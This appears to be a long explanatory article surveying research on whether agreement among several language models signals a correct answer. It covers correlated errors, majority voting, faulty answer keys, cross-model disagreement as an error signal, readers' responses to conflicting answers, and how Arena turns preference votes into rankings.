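Kohli repeated the test on two more sets of sentence tasks and on RewardBench, a benchmark with an existing answer key, where the panel picked the better of two responses. The last column gives Kohli's estimate of how the vote would have scored if the nine models had kept their individual error patterns but erred independently.

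| Test | Effective votes | Panel's vote is right | Best single model is right | Independent models, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (main test) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The best single model matched the panel on one test and beat it on three. Kohli also tried giving more weight to the more accurate models, and using a standard method that estimates each voter's reliability from the pattern of votes. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel's result and the result predicted for independent votes on any test. Changing the temperature or the wording of the prompt barely changed the effective number of votes, and asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94.

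Unanimous answers on the main test were less reliable than they would have been if the models' errors were independent. The nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were right on 290 of these, or 90.9%. Kohli calculates that nine independent voters of similar accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time when they agreed. Nine independent models that were each right about 68% of the time would all be right on only roughly 3% of items, whereas these nine were all right on 29%. They were all wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. They all chose the same wrong label on 29 of these and split between the two wrong labels on the other 22.

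The study makes the panel look worse than it would to someone using it, because it counts any departure from the most common human label as an error, and the humans often disagreed. At least 80 of the 100 annotators chose the same label on only 179 items, so on many of the others a model could be marked wrong for agreeing with a large minority. Even on those 179 items, though, the panel had only 2.67 effective votes, so disagreement among the annotators doesn't fully explain the panel's poor result.

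The comparison with the best single model also assumes that someone knows which model is best, which requires reference answers. For a person who can't tell which model suits the question, a model picked at random is the more relevant comparison. In the main test, such a pick would be right 67.5% of the time on average across the nine models, 4.5 points below the panel's vote at 72%.

A test with more recent models shows the same pattern. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. Some, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, came out in 2026, and others, such as Llama 3.3 and Command R, were older. The models averaged 74.6%. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, which beat 11 of the models, but the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%, and the paper concludes that voting does not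 help. If the models' errors had been independent, a vote among 15 models with the same average accuracy would have been right about 98% of the time.

Manrique and colleagues also report that when models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. This figure may not be comparable with the 60% on HELM, because a question-by-question average can include questions that only one or two models failed.

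Combining numerical estimates seems to give even fewer effective votes. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models estimated quantities that are hard to look up, and different models' errors had a correlation of 0.59. Thirty answers with that correlation carry as much information as 1.65 independent ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) had GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model forecast 568 events and found an average correlation of 0.77, which makes the three forecasters equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

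The forecasting figure exaggerates the problem. A forecast's error is the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is the same for every forecaster. If three forecasters each give heads a 50% chance on every toss of a fair coin, their errors are perfectly correlated, although none of them has made a mistake. The paper contrasts its result with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research, but that comparison is fair only if the questions were equally unpredictable.

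### Why a model from another family helps so little

The usual remedy for shared errors is to ask models from different families, meaning different developers' lines of models. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open models from five families, ranging from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. Their formula, given earlier, splits shared errors into those that would occur even if the models erred independently and those that come from the correlation between their errors. Adding a model from another family reduces only the second kind, and may increase the first if that model is less accurate.

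The error rates also limit how often two models can make the same mistake, whatever the correlation. They can't both accept a false claim more often than the more accurate model does, so the maximum is 5% in the earlier example of models with error rates of 10% and 5%. There is also a minimum when the error rates add up to more than 100%. If one model accepts 70% of false claims and the other accepts 60%, they must overlap on at least 30%. Just over half of the model pairs had error rates that added up to more than 100% when they answered directly, because the models tended to say yes.

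To compare model families, the researchers used probes, small classifiers that use a model's internal activity to predict whether a claim is true. The table gives the results for one type of probe in the three families that had more than one model.

| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Shared errors expected from the error rates alone | 4.9% | 5.1% |
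| Shared errors added by correlation | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| False claims that both accept | 9.8% | 8.9% |

The correlation between two models' errors was about a fifth lower when the models came from different families. But correlation accounted for only half of the shared errors in same-family pairs, and the models' error rates contributed slightly more in mixed pairs, so the total rate of shared errors fell by less than one percentage point. With a second type of probe, it didn't fall at all. The rate ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of models and the subject mattered far more than whether the models came from the same family.

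These figures describe probes, not answers that a user would read, but the rest of the paper suggests that accuracy matters at least as much for answers. When the researchers used the models' own yes-or-no answers and corrected for the habit of saying yes, both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of false claims. Independent models with the same error rates would both have accepted 9.3%, so correlation accounted for the other 4 points.

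Kohli also found little benefit from mixing model families when the models gave written answers. Errors had an average correlation of 0.44 between models from the same company and 0.39 between models from different companies. The three most strongly correlated pairs were all from different companies: Claude and Gemini, GPT-4o and Claude, and Mistral and DeepSeek. When Kohli kept only the best model from each company, the remaining seven had 1.93 effective votes, fewer than the original nine models had.

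A more promising approach is to choose models that behave differently. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts. They measured how similar two models' responses were by how much a file-compression program could shorten them when it compressed them together, since text with similar sequences and structure compresses well together. They adjusted for length and the mix of characters. Pairs of models that differed more on this measure chose the same wrong answer less often on ten unrelated tests, though the link was modest. Panels of five models chosen for their differences gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally accurate panels chosen at random, and slightly more right answers (72.4 compared with 71.6).

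### Finding shared errors without an answer key

Calculating error rates and correlations requires questions with known answers, but Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared errors without them. For example, a researcher can ask two models whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether 61 is larger than 72. Exactly one of these claims is true, so a model that accepts both has made a mistake. If both models accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim, even if the researcher doesn't know which one it is.

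Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs of claims and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of the ten, both models also accept the true claim, so the check proves six shared errors. In the other four, at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. Such a model's answers are consistent, so without the reference answer they look the same as those of a model that got the question right.

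The check therefore gives only a minimum for shared errors, and for some models that minimum is low. After the correction for saying yes too often, it detected between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' own answers, depending on the subject. A model that has learned to answer opposite questions consistently will rarely fail the check, even when it is wrong. Passing is therefore weak evidence that a model is right, but two models that fail on the same pair of questions have certainly shared an error.

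### Confident errors and shared interpretations

Asking one model repeatedly can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. In the main part of Ding's study, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its attempts on 77% of the GPQA results, and those answers were wrong 48% of the time. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini was this consistent on 62% of results, and was then wrong 36% of the time. GPT-4.1 was more consistent but no more accurate overall, which made its consistency a less useful sign that an answer was right.

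Many of these errors recurred even though each participant worded their own prompts. GPT-4.1 gave a consistent wrong answer to 28% of the GPQA questions for every participant who asked them, so the errors can't all have come from unlucky phrasing or random token choices. Some errors also recurred across companies. In Ding's comparison of GPT-4.1 with Claude, all four models got the same six of the 46 questions wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model shared a wrong answer, both had usually given it with high consistency, so a user who asked each model several times would have seen apparently strong confirmation.

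The Claude part of the study was exploratory, with only ten attempts per question and no control over temperature. It repeated one pattern from the GPT-4.1 results. Opus 4.7, the largest Claude model tested, was the most consistent, but Sonnet 4.6 was right slightly more often. When their answers were highly consistent, Sonnet was wrong 20% of the time and Opus 36%.

*Agreement Is Not Validity*, published in October 2026, tested GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5, the most recent models in this group of studies. As described earlier, the models agreed with one another about students' difficulties in mathematics much more than they agreed with labels that two people had settled on. Their mistakes were also similar. Whenever the human label was anything other than a conceptual gap, meaning a wrong mathematical idea, the models' most common mistake was to label the difficulty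 a conceptual gap.

In one transcript, a student correctly works out two steps of a division before the recording becomes unclear. The human raters decided there was too little evidence for a diagnosis, but all three models diagnosed a conceptual gap. The raters withheld a diagnosis on 21 of the 100 items, while each model did so on only 9 or 10.

Combining the three models didn't correct the tendency. On the scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their majority vote scored 0.57 against the human labels, while the best single model scored 0.60. A newer Gemini model with the maximum reasoning effort scored 0.59. Voting cancels out mistakes when they are in different directions, but most of these were in the same direction.

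Some of the human labels may be wrong. The two raters initially disagreed on 29 items and settled them by discussion, and other raters might have settled them differently. But these raters worked without seeing the models' answers, and their decision not to diagnose a student whose words are missing seems sound. The models therefore agreed on a wrong answer in at least some cases.

### What causes shared errors

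Matching wrong answers alone don't show why models made the same mistake. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* lists three explanations, any of which would produce the correlations it measured: the models learned from similar text, something about the questions misled them, or the answer key was wrong. Researchers have direct evidence that faulty keys and misleading questions cause some of these matches. Similar training data is the explanation people mention most often, but it is the hardest to test and remains largely conjecture.

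Faults in tests are common. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), an expert audit of physics tests, distinguishes three causes of apparent model errors: the model may be wrong, the grading software may fail to recognise a correct answer in another form, or the question or its reference answer may be defective. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) examined leading models' errors on older tests where scores were already very high. On most of these tests, most of the apparent errors came from wrong labels or bad questions.

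When a question's answer key is wrong, every model that knows the right answer is marked wrong for giving it, and the models appear to share an error. This could explain part of the finding that more accurate models share more errors. Suppose 2% of the questions on a four-option test have a wrong key, and all other errors are spread at random over the three wrong options. Two mediocre models that are both marked wrong on the same 20% of questions will match on all of the 2% and on a third of the other 18%, so they give the same answer on 40% of the questions they both miss. Two strong models that are both marked wrong on only 4% will match on the same 2% and on a third of the other 2%, which raises the share to 67%. The strong models look much more alike, although their real mistakes are just as independent. Nobody has shown how much of the effect on HELM comes from wrong keys.

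Unanimous disagreement with the answer key can help to find these faults. On 134 of the 1,500 image questions in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, every model that gave a readable answer chose the same option, but the key had a different one. The paper treats these questions only as candidates for correction, because its models often shared real mistakes. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) is similarly cautious about questions on which all its test runs agreed against the key. Its researchers checked three disputed GPQA questions by hand and found independent evidence that one had a wrong key. Another was ambiguous, and the third listed the same wrong option twice.

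More elaborate statistics can find mislabelled questions fairly reliably. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) used the pattern of many models' results to flag suspicious questions. Of the flagged questions, 81% were mislabelled or a matter of opinion, compared with 3% of the rest.

Other questions have a correct answer key but mislead every model in the same way. Manrique and colleagues examined the ten questions on Colombian law that the most models failed. Two asked about a government resolution that the prompt didn't include. One depended on a court ruling from after the models' training. Two had "both" or "none" as the right option, and models tended to prefer a specific, plausible-sounding answer. One had a defective option that read "thirty percent (10%)". The researchers describe these as likely causes but didn't test them, for example by supplying the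 missing resolution. Even so, adding a missing document to the prompt may remove an error that adding more models would not.

Some questions are harder than others, which is enough to make models' errors coincide. Kohli, however, concluded that difficulty explained little of the correlation between models' errors. Shuffling each model's errors among items with similar levels of human annotator disagreement reduced the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.06, so that disagreement accounted for only a small part of it. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), which tested language models on judging their teammates, attributes most joint failure to shared difficulty. A calculation based only on how difficult each teammate was to judge and how accurate each model was predicted 3.8 to 11.2 times as many joint errors as would be expected if the models erred independently.

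These conclusions may conflict less than they seem to, because "difficulty" can mean different things. Kohli measured it by disagreement among people. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* uses a type of calculation that normally estimates difficulty from the test-takers' own errors. A question that people find easy but that misleads every model would count as easy by Kohli's measure and difficult by the other.

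A shared bias toward certain answer letters seems to matter little across models. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for patterns in the errors of 24 models that their general skill didn't explain. The largest was a bias toward certain letters, which stayed with those letters when Ali rotated the options. This pattern depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, and only a weaker pattern remained when that model was excluded.

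Training is the remaining possible cause. The best evidence for it is that models on Hugging Face with the same base architecture or the same developer share more errors, even after allowing for accuracy. But this is a correlation, and it doesn't separate the effects of data, design and tuning. Tieman and Markou attribute the similarity of their 38 models to convergence in training data, architectures and methods, and perhaps to developers training models on one another's outputs, but they call this their intuition. Ding suggests that the final stage of training, in which developers tune a model towards responses that people prefer, may make it concentrate on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right, but did not test this. None of these studies ran a proper test, which would train otherwise identical models on separate collections of text and compare their errors.

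In the tutoring study, all three models received the same instructions and the same 17 worked examples, so the prompt may also have pushed them towards the same diagnosis. Pasting one prompt into several models creates the same risk.

### Why agreement can still be good evidence in mathematics

In Liu's experiment, described earlier, four models that agreed on competition problems were almost always right. Yet their errors had an average correlation of 0.47, higher than the 0.39 for Kohli's panel. By Kohli's formula, that correlation makes four models worth about 1.7 independent votes.

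The formula depends on whether models fail on the same questions, but not on whether they give the same wrong answer. Suppose three models are all right on 60% of questions and all wrong on 12%. If each question has only one possible wrong answer, the models also agree on that 12%, and their unanimous answers are right 83% of the time. If the answers are numbers and the models give the same wrong number on only 1% of the questions they all get wrong, their unanimous answers are right 99.8% of the time. The error correlation is the same in both cases. Kohli's models had two wrong labels to choose from, whereas an AIME question has 999 possible wrong answers.

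The studies also compare their panels with different baselines. Liu compared several models with one model sampled repeatedly. Kohli compared them with the panel's best member and with the accuracy predicted for independent voters. A panel can do better than one model sampled repeatedly without beating its best member or matching independent voters. Kohli's panel was more accurate than its average member but fell 22 points short of the accuracy predicted for independent voters.

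The tasks also differ in how much wrong answers vary. Mistakes in a long calculation tend to lead to different wrong answers. Ding found that even one model, answering the same AIME problem repeatedly, often did not give the same wrong number each time. Classifying a student's difficulty or the relation between two sentences depends mainly on one judgement, so models that share a habit of interpretation can all make the same mistake.

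Shared errors may be too rare to matter on easy mathematics. Tieman and Markou studied cases in which all five members of a panel were wrong, and had to leave out the primary-school problems of GSM8K because they produced too few such cases.

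## What disagreement reveals and what it leaves undecided

If two answers to a factual question contradict each other, at least one is wrong. The disagreement doesn't show which one, and both may be wrong, so the reader still has to look up the answer.

With more models, the largest group of matching answers sets a minimum number of errors. If five models answer a question that has one right answer and only three of them match, at least two are wrong. If the three share a mistake, three to five are wrong. Disagreement over many questions also limits how accurate the models can be. Two models that contradict each other on 20% of questions have error rates that add up to at least 20%, so they are wrong at least 10% of the time on average. There is no corresponding maximum, because both could be wrong on every question where they agree.

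These limits apply only when the models all answered the same question and that question has one right answer, which is often not the case.

### Why two answers differ

The simplest cause of disagreement is an error by one model. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, give the example of a small Llama model that dated the United States' entry into the Second World War to 1942. A model that answers 1941 contradicts it, and any reference book shows that 1941 is correct.

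Even a single model can give contradictory answers by chance. *One vs. Many* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2024) reports that ChatGPT sometimes named Japan as the country with the highest life expectancy and sometimes Hong Kong. Asking again exposes this kind of variation. Chance can also combine with other causes, as in this example, where the ranking changes from year to year and people may not agree that Hong Kong counts as a country.

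Two models can disagree because an ambiguous prompt lets them answer different questions. In 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact tested leading chatbots on questions about public life, including some where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. According to its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, several models gave a single answer as if one nation's rules applied everywhere. If two chatbots described different nations' rules, they would contradict each other, and naming the nation in the prompt would remove the conflict. Even a slight rewording can change a model's answer. In *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) asked Gemini whether the clothes in a photograph of an outfit matched, and it replied that they didn't really. When they asked whether the clothes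 went well with each other, it called them a fairly standard casual combination.

Answers also differ because models use different sources or information from different dates. Full Fact found chatbots presenting outdated policies and figures as current. In a separate trial, it asked chatbots about false claims circulating online and recorded 39 major errors in five months. Some chatbots corrected themselves within days, often citing the charity's own articles, while others stayed wrong. A chatbot that changes its answer from one day to the next may therefore have found a better source.

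No reference answer can settle disagreements about values or taste, such as whether an outfit is smart enough for the office or how much risk a saver should take. The reader can compare the reasons each model gives, but the choice depends on what the reader wants.

### How much a model varies on its own

Disagreement between two models is evidence that they differ only if they disagree with each other more often than each disagrees with itself, on average. Suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer, and model A gives the right one 90% of the time and model B 60% of the time. An answer from A and an answer from B will differ 42% of the time (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6). But two answers from A will differ 18% of the time and two from B 48%, an average of 33%, so the difference between the models adds only 9 percentage points.

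The added disagreement is half the sum of the squared differences between the models' probabilities for each answer, here ½ × (0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.09. It is zero when the two models give each answer with the same probability. Two copies of model B would still contradict each other 48% of the time, so a reader who saw one answer from each might well conclude that they were different models.

Full Fact measured this kind of variation by asking the chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff annotated the repeated responses to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. A chatbot counted as consistent if it gave materially the same answer over time and when staff asked the question in different ways. Many answers were reliable, but a handful were clearly inconsistent, and one model stopped giving a coherent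 answer altogether. Anyone who compared two chatbots on a single day could have mistaken such a lapse for a lasting difference between them.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured how answers from 18 recent models varied on questions that people find easy, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The test has 544 prompts in 136 families, each with an original prompt and three close variants that change, for example, the names or layout. Every model answered every prompt six times, without web search or other tools.

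The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. The researchers then calculated how often a model would answer all four prompts in a family correctly four times each, for a total of 16 correct answers. The five models averaged 86% on this measure. Repetition alone lowered their scores only a little, since they got all four tries at a single prompt right 94% to 97.5% of the time, so most of the drop came from requiring success on four different prompts.

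The published scores also show how often four answers to one prompt would include both right and wrong ones.

| Model | One try is right | All four tries are right | All four tries fail | Some right, some not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 2.1% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 2.1% | 2.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 4.7% | 3.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 5.8% | 6.4% |
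| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 14.6% | 24.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 16.4% | 31.0% |

How much answers vary by chance evidently depends on the model. If GPT-6.2 Astra contradicts another model on a question like these, Astra would probably give the same answer again. If asked repeatedly, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite would give both right and wrong answers to nearly a third of the prompts, so a single answer from it is a poor guide to its usual answer.

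Most of Astra's remaining errors are concentrated on a few prompts, where asking again rarely helps. If each of its answers had an independent 97.8% chance of being right, it would get all 16 right only 70% of the time, but it did so 92% of the time. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the 16-answer test came from prompts that a model failed on all six tries.

Small changes to a prompt often affected the results more than repeating the same prompt did. Among the 12 best models, most families with any failures had them on only one of the four prompts. Different models also tended to fail on the same variant. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt, but models rarely failed the other three. Comparing models on only one wording can therefore make the whole panel look better or worse than another wording would.

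These rates don't apply to everyday questions. Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that had made at least one of their trial models fail, and about three quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images.

### Disagreement as an error alarm

Suppose a reader relies on model A, which is right on 90% of four-option questions, and checks its answers against model B, which is right on 80%. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, the models disagree on 27% of questions. Those questions include 93% of the ones A gets wrong, but A is still right on 66% of the questions where the models disagree.

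When models share errors, disagreement detects fewer of them. Suppose the models are both wrong on the same 6% of questions, rather than the 2% expected under independence, which implies an error correlation of 0.33. Suppose also that they give the same wrong answer on 60% of those questions, the rate reported earlier for models on the HELM leaderboard. Disagreement then reveals only 64% of A's errors, and A is still right in 69% of the cases where the answers differ.

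Gorbett and Jana tested a warning signal that requires less computation because the second model doesn't write its own answer. Instead, it processes the question together with the first model's answer and assigns each token of that answer a probability, given the text before it. The researchers average the logarithms of these probabilities, reverse the sign and take the exponential. They call the result cross-model perplexity, and it is higher when the second model assigns lower probabilities to the first model's tokens.

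Suppose an answer has four tokens, to which the second model gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9. The surprise is 1 divided by the fourth root of their product, or 1.14. If the last token is instead a wrong date with a probability of 0.02, the surprise rises to 2.96. In the example about the Second World War, the second model gave a low probability to "1942".

The researchers scored each alarm by how often a randomly chosen wrong answer sets it off more strongly than a randomly chosen right one. An alarm no better than chance scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, the second model's surprise scored 0.73 on average, while the first model's own uncertainty scored 0.59. The uncertainty measure does badly on confident errors, because the model gives those wrong answers a high probability.

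The advantage was much smaller on the primary-school mathematics problems of GSM8K (0.62 compared with 0.58). On the trivia questions of TriviaQA, when the models had no supporting text to read, the first model's own uncertainty was a better signal of error than the second model's surprise (0.78 compared with 0.75).

Comparing the two models' written answers usually worked better. The scores below are averages for pairs of models whose accuracy differed by more than five percentage points.

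| Test | Second model's surprise | Whether the two models' answers differ | Variation among ten answers from the first model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| TriviaQA with supporting text | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| TriviaQA without it | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| GSM8K | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.73 |

One answer from a second model was a better warning than ten from the first on three of the four tests. The second model was more accurate in all of these pairs, which makes its disagreement especially informative. A reader who doesn't know which model is better would learn less. The surprise measure is mainly useful to developers, because it needs the second model's token probabilities, which chat windows don't normally show. It takes far less computation than generating a second answer.

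A second model's surprise at an answer fails to reveal an error when both models have the same gap in their knowledge. When Qwen2.5-7B checked Mistral-7B's answers on TriviaQA, its surprise scored 0.42, worse than chance, while Mistral's own uncertainty scored 0.85. Gorbett and Jana also warn that a correct answer can seem surprising because its phrasing is unusual. All seven models in their study were small and open, with at most 8 billion parameters each.

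In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied the errors that are hardest to detect by asking a model the same question repeatedly. They gave Qwen and Llama models science and trivia questions. When a model answered wrongly, they drew 15 more answers from it and called the error self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the first. On the science questions, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between tries than smaller models did, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

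A standard method that looks for variation between a model's answers scored 0.82 to 0.92 at detecting errors that varied. On self-consistent errors, which the model repeats when asked again, it scored 0.36 to 0.54, about as good as guessing or worse. This follows largely from the definition, but it means that as models get larger, a growing share of their remaining errors won't be exposed by asking again.

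A second model can expose many self-consistent errors. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This figure can be consistent with the 60% match on HELM because the two have different denominators. The 60% counts only questions that both models got wrong, while the 9.6% counts every question on which Qwen made such an error, including those that the much larger Llama answered correctly. For example, if Llama got 16% of those questions wrong and matched Qwen's error on 60% of that 16%, the result would also be 9.6%. Tan and colleagues used models from 2024, and Ding's small comparison of GPT-4.1 with Claude, described earlier, found more overlap.

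### Choosing among conflicting answers

After an alarm, the reader still has to choose an answer. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) sets out a limit on how accurate any method of choosing can be. A perfect chooser would pick a right answer whenever at least one model in the panel gave one, so it would fail only on questions that every model gets wrong. Accuracy therefore can't exceed one minus the share of those questions, called the all-wrong rate. The limit applies to votes and any other method that returns one of the models' answers, but not to a reader who looks the answer up or works it out afresh.

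Chen measured this limit for 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on a mix of four tests and on the harder MMLU-Pro.

| | Easier mix (480 questions) | MMLU-Pro (200 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 92.3% | 85.0% |
| Every model is wrong | 3.3% | 3.0% |
| Perfect choice among the answers | 96.7% | 97.0% |
| Gain from perfect choice | 4.4 points | 12.0 points |

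The all-wrong rates are nearly the same, so the larger gain on MMLU-Pro comes from the best model's lower score, which leaves more errors that another model could correct. Both rates are based on few questions, 16 in the easier mix and six in MMLU-Pro.

Chen tested four routers, which automatically choose a model for each question, on the easier mix, and all fell far short of the limit. The most successful scored 90.6% on held-out questions, compared with 90.1% for the best single model, a difference that could be due to chance. Two others did worse than the best single model. The fourth used GPT-5 mini, which read each question with a description of every model's strengths and always picked the model that was best overall.

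These routers saw only the question and had to predict which model would get it right. Their failure doesn't show that careful readers would fail too, because readers who have the answers can look for contradictions and check the reasons and sources. Majority voting does use the answers, but it also did badly. Averaged over all 455 possible panels of three, a vote was 2 points less accurate than the panel's best member on the easier mix and 10 points less accurate on MMLU-Pro, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one.

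The models' accuracy and the correlation between each pair's errors aren't enough to determine the limit. Suppose two panels of three models answer the same four yes-or-no questions.

| Question | Models that are right in panel 1 | Models that are right in panel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | None |
| 2 | A | B and C |
| 3 | B | A and C |
| 4 | C | A and B |

In both panels, each model is right on two of the four questions. Any two models in the same panel are both right on one question and both wrong on one, so their errors are uncorrelated. Yet a perfect chooser would do better with panel 1, getting all four questions right instead of three, while a majority vote would do much better with panel 2, getting three right instead of one.

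Chen found that correlations also mislead in practice. On MATH-500, all 67 language models were wrong on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of language models predicted 2.1%.

The best score possible from choosing among the models' answers also depends on the question format. When 52 models answered 130 GPQA science questions as multiple choice, at least one model got each question right. When Chen removed the options from 79 of the questions and had five language models grade the replies, all the models answering them failed the same ten (12.7%). Guessing probably explains part of the difference. If ten models guess at random among four options, at least one will be right 94% of the time. A perfect chooser would get credit for that lucky guess, but a reader would have no way to recognise it. A multiple-choice test can therefore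 make a panel of models seem to have more usable knowledge than it does.

The rate at which all models are wrong also differs from the rate at which they all make the same mistake. In Kohli's main test, described earlier, all nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. They chose the same wrong label on 29 of these, so a reader would have had no warning. Disagreement on the other 22 would have warned the reader, but none of the answers was right. Choosing well would have mattered only on the 659 items where some models were right and others wrong. Picking the right answer whenever at least one model gave it would have scored 94.9%, compared with 72% for the majority vote.

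### What readers do when answers conflict

Lee and colleagues showed 252 people one, two or three AI-written passages about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Some passages correctly named the United Kingdom and others named Germany. The researchers generated the passages with GPT-3.5 and edited them to differ in little except the answer and its supporting details. Participants gave their own answer first, then read the passages and answered three questions about the subject.

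People who saw conflicting passages rated the AI as less capable (by about 0.16 standard deviations) and scored slightly higher on the questions (by about 0.13). Some said the conflict made them stop and think. With three passages, the effect on scores was no longer statistically significant. Those who noticed the conflict often chose the passage that seemed more logical or fluent, or that fitted what they already believed, none of which shows that a passage is correct.

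Disagreement kept some people from accepting a wrong answer, but it also discouraged others from accepting a right one. The table shows the share of people who switched to the majority's answer after starting with a different one. It compares people who read three passages in this experiment with people who had three advisers in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment.

| Task | Right majority, unanimous | Right majority, split | Wrong majority, unanimous | Wrong majority, split |
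|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobel laureates | 92% | 71% | 89% | 69% |
| Income | 90% | 46% | 79% | 40% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 58% | 25% |
| Speed dating | 59% | 37% | 68% | 35% |

Each Nobel figure is based on between nine and 38 people, but in all four tasks a dissenting answer made people less likely to follow the majority, whether the majority was right or wrong. People seem to have become more cautious in general when answers differed, without being able to tell which side was right.

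Caution is still useful when a split majority is less reliable than a unanimous one. In Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, people with three advisers became more accurate on all three tasks after reading split advice. People with five advisers also improved when the panel split four to one, but not measurably when it split three to two. Some participants said disagreement confused them.

The experiment in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) also found that participants relied significantly less on a model's inconsistent responses (about 62% of the time) than on consistent ones. A conflict can also appear within a single answer. In the controlled experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, some explanations for wrong answers contained contradictory statements, which give a reader reason to doubt the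 answer without consulting a second model.

How a tool presents differences affects whether people notice them. Chen and colleagues studied image descriptions with 15 blind and partially sighted people, who can't easily check a description against the picture. Their tool collected three descriptions from each of three models, to capture variation within models as well as between them. It could list all nine, summarise where the models agreed and differed, or merge the descriptions into one that included the alternatives, such as a chair that is "red, pink, or magenta".

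Participants identified 4.9 times as many unreliable claims with the merged description and the summary together as with a single description. They also rated the descriptions less reliable overall. All but one preferred seeing the variations to a single description, and 11 of the 15 liked the summary best.

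## Why the preferred answer may not be the correct one

In a preference vote, a reader may choose an answer because they liked it, because it seemed to help, or because they believed it. In the savings example, a saver might like the mistaken plan for investing £25,000, and it might even help them if it gets them to compare funds they had put off looking at. A vote for that plan counts as much as a vote for an answer that corrects the figure.

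Readers can tell immediately whether they like an answer, but they find out whether it helped only after acting on it. A vote cast right after reading can therefore show only that the answer seemed helpful. To find out whether the answer is true, readers need a reference answer.

### When preference is the right measure

Preference is the right measure for tone, clarity and taste, where the reader's own reaction matters. NVIDIA's guide to its voting tool recommends votes for subjective judgements, such as which of two captions reads better, and an automatic score where a right answer exists. Many requests need both measures. If a tenant asks for a polite letter to a landlord, the tenant is the best judge of the tone, but the notice period depends on the contract and the law.

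Tastes also differ, so a ranking averaged over many voters may not suit a particular reader. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) used 115,396 votes from the website Arena to estimate what people like in a response. They estimated that a voter with average tastes would choose a response with a table over an otherwise identical one without a table 54% of the time, but that 42% of users prefer the one without. When they simulated users with this range of tastes, the best single model for the average user was not the best for 53% of them.

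### How Arena turns votes into scores

Arena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena, publishes the best-known ranking of language models by user preference. As Arena's *How It Works* explains, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one before the site reveals their names. Visitors can also declare a tie or reject both answers. According to Arena's *FAQ*, a vote counts towards the ranking only if the visitor cast it before seeing the names. Hiding the names keeps a company's reputation from influencing the vote, but it doesn't help visitors check whether the answers are correct.

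Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952, to convert the votes into a single score for each language model. The gap between two scores gives the predicted odds that voters will choose the higher-scoring model over the other. On the usual scale, a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

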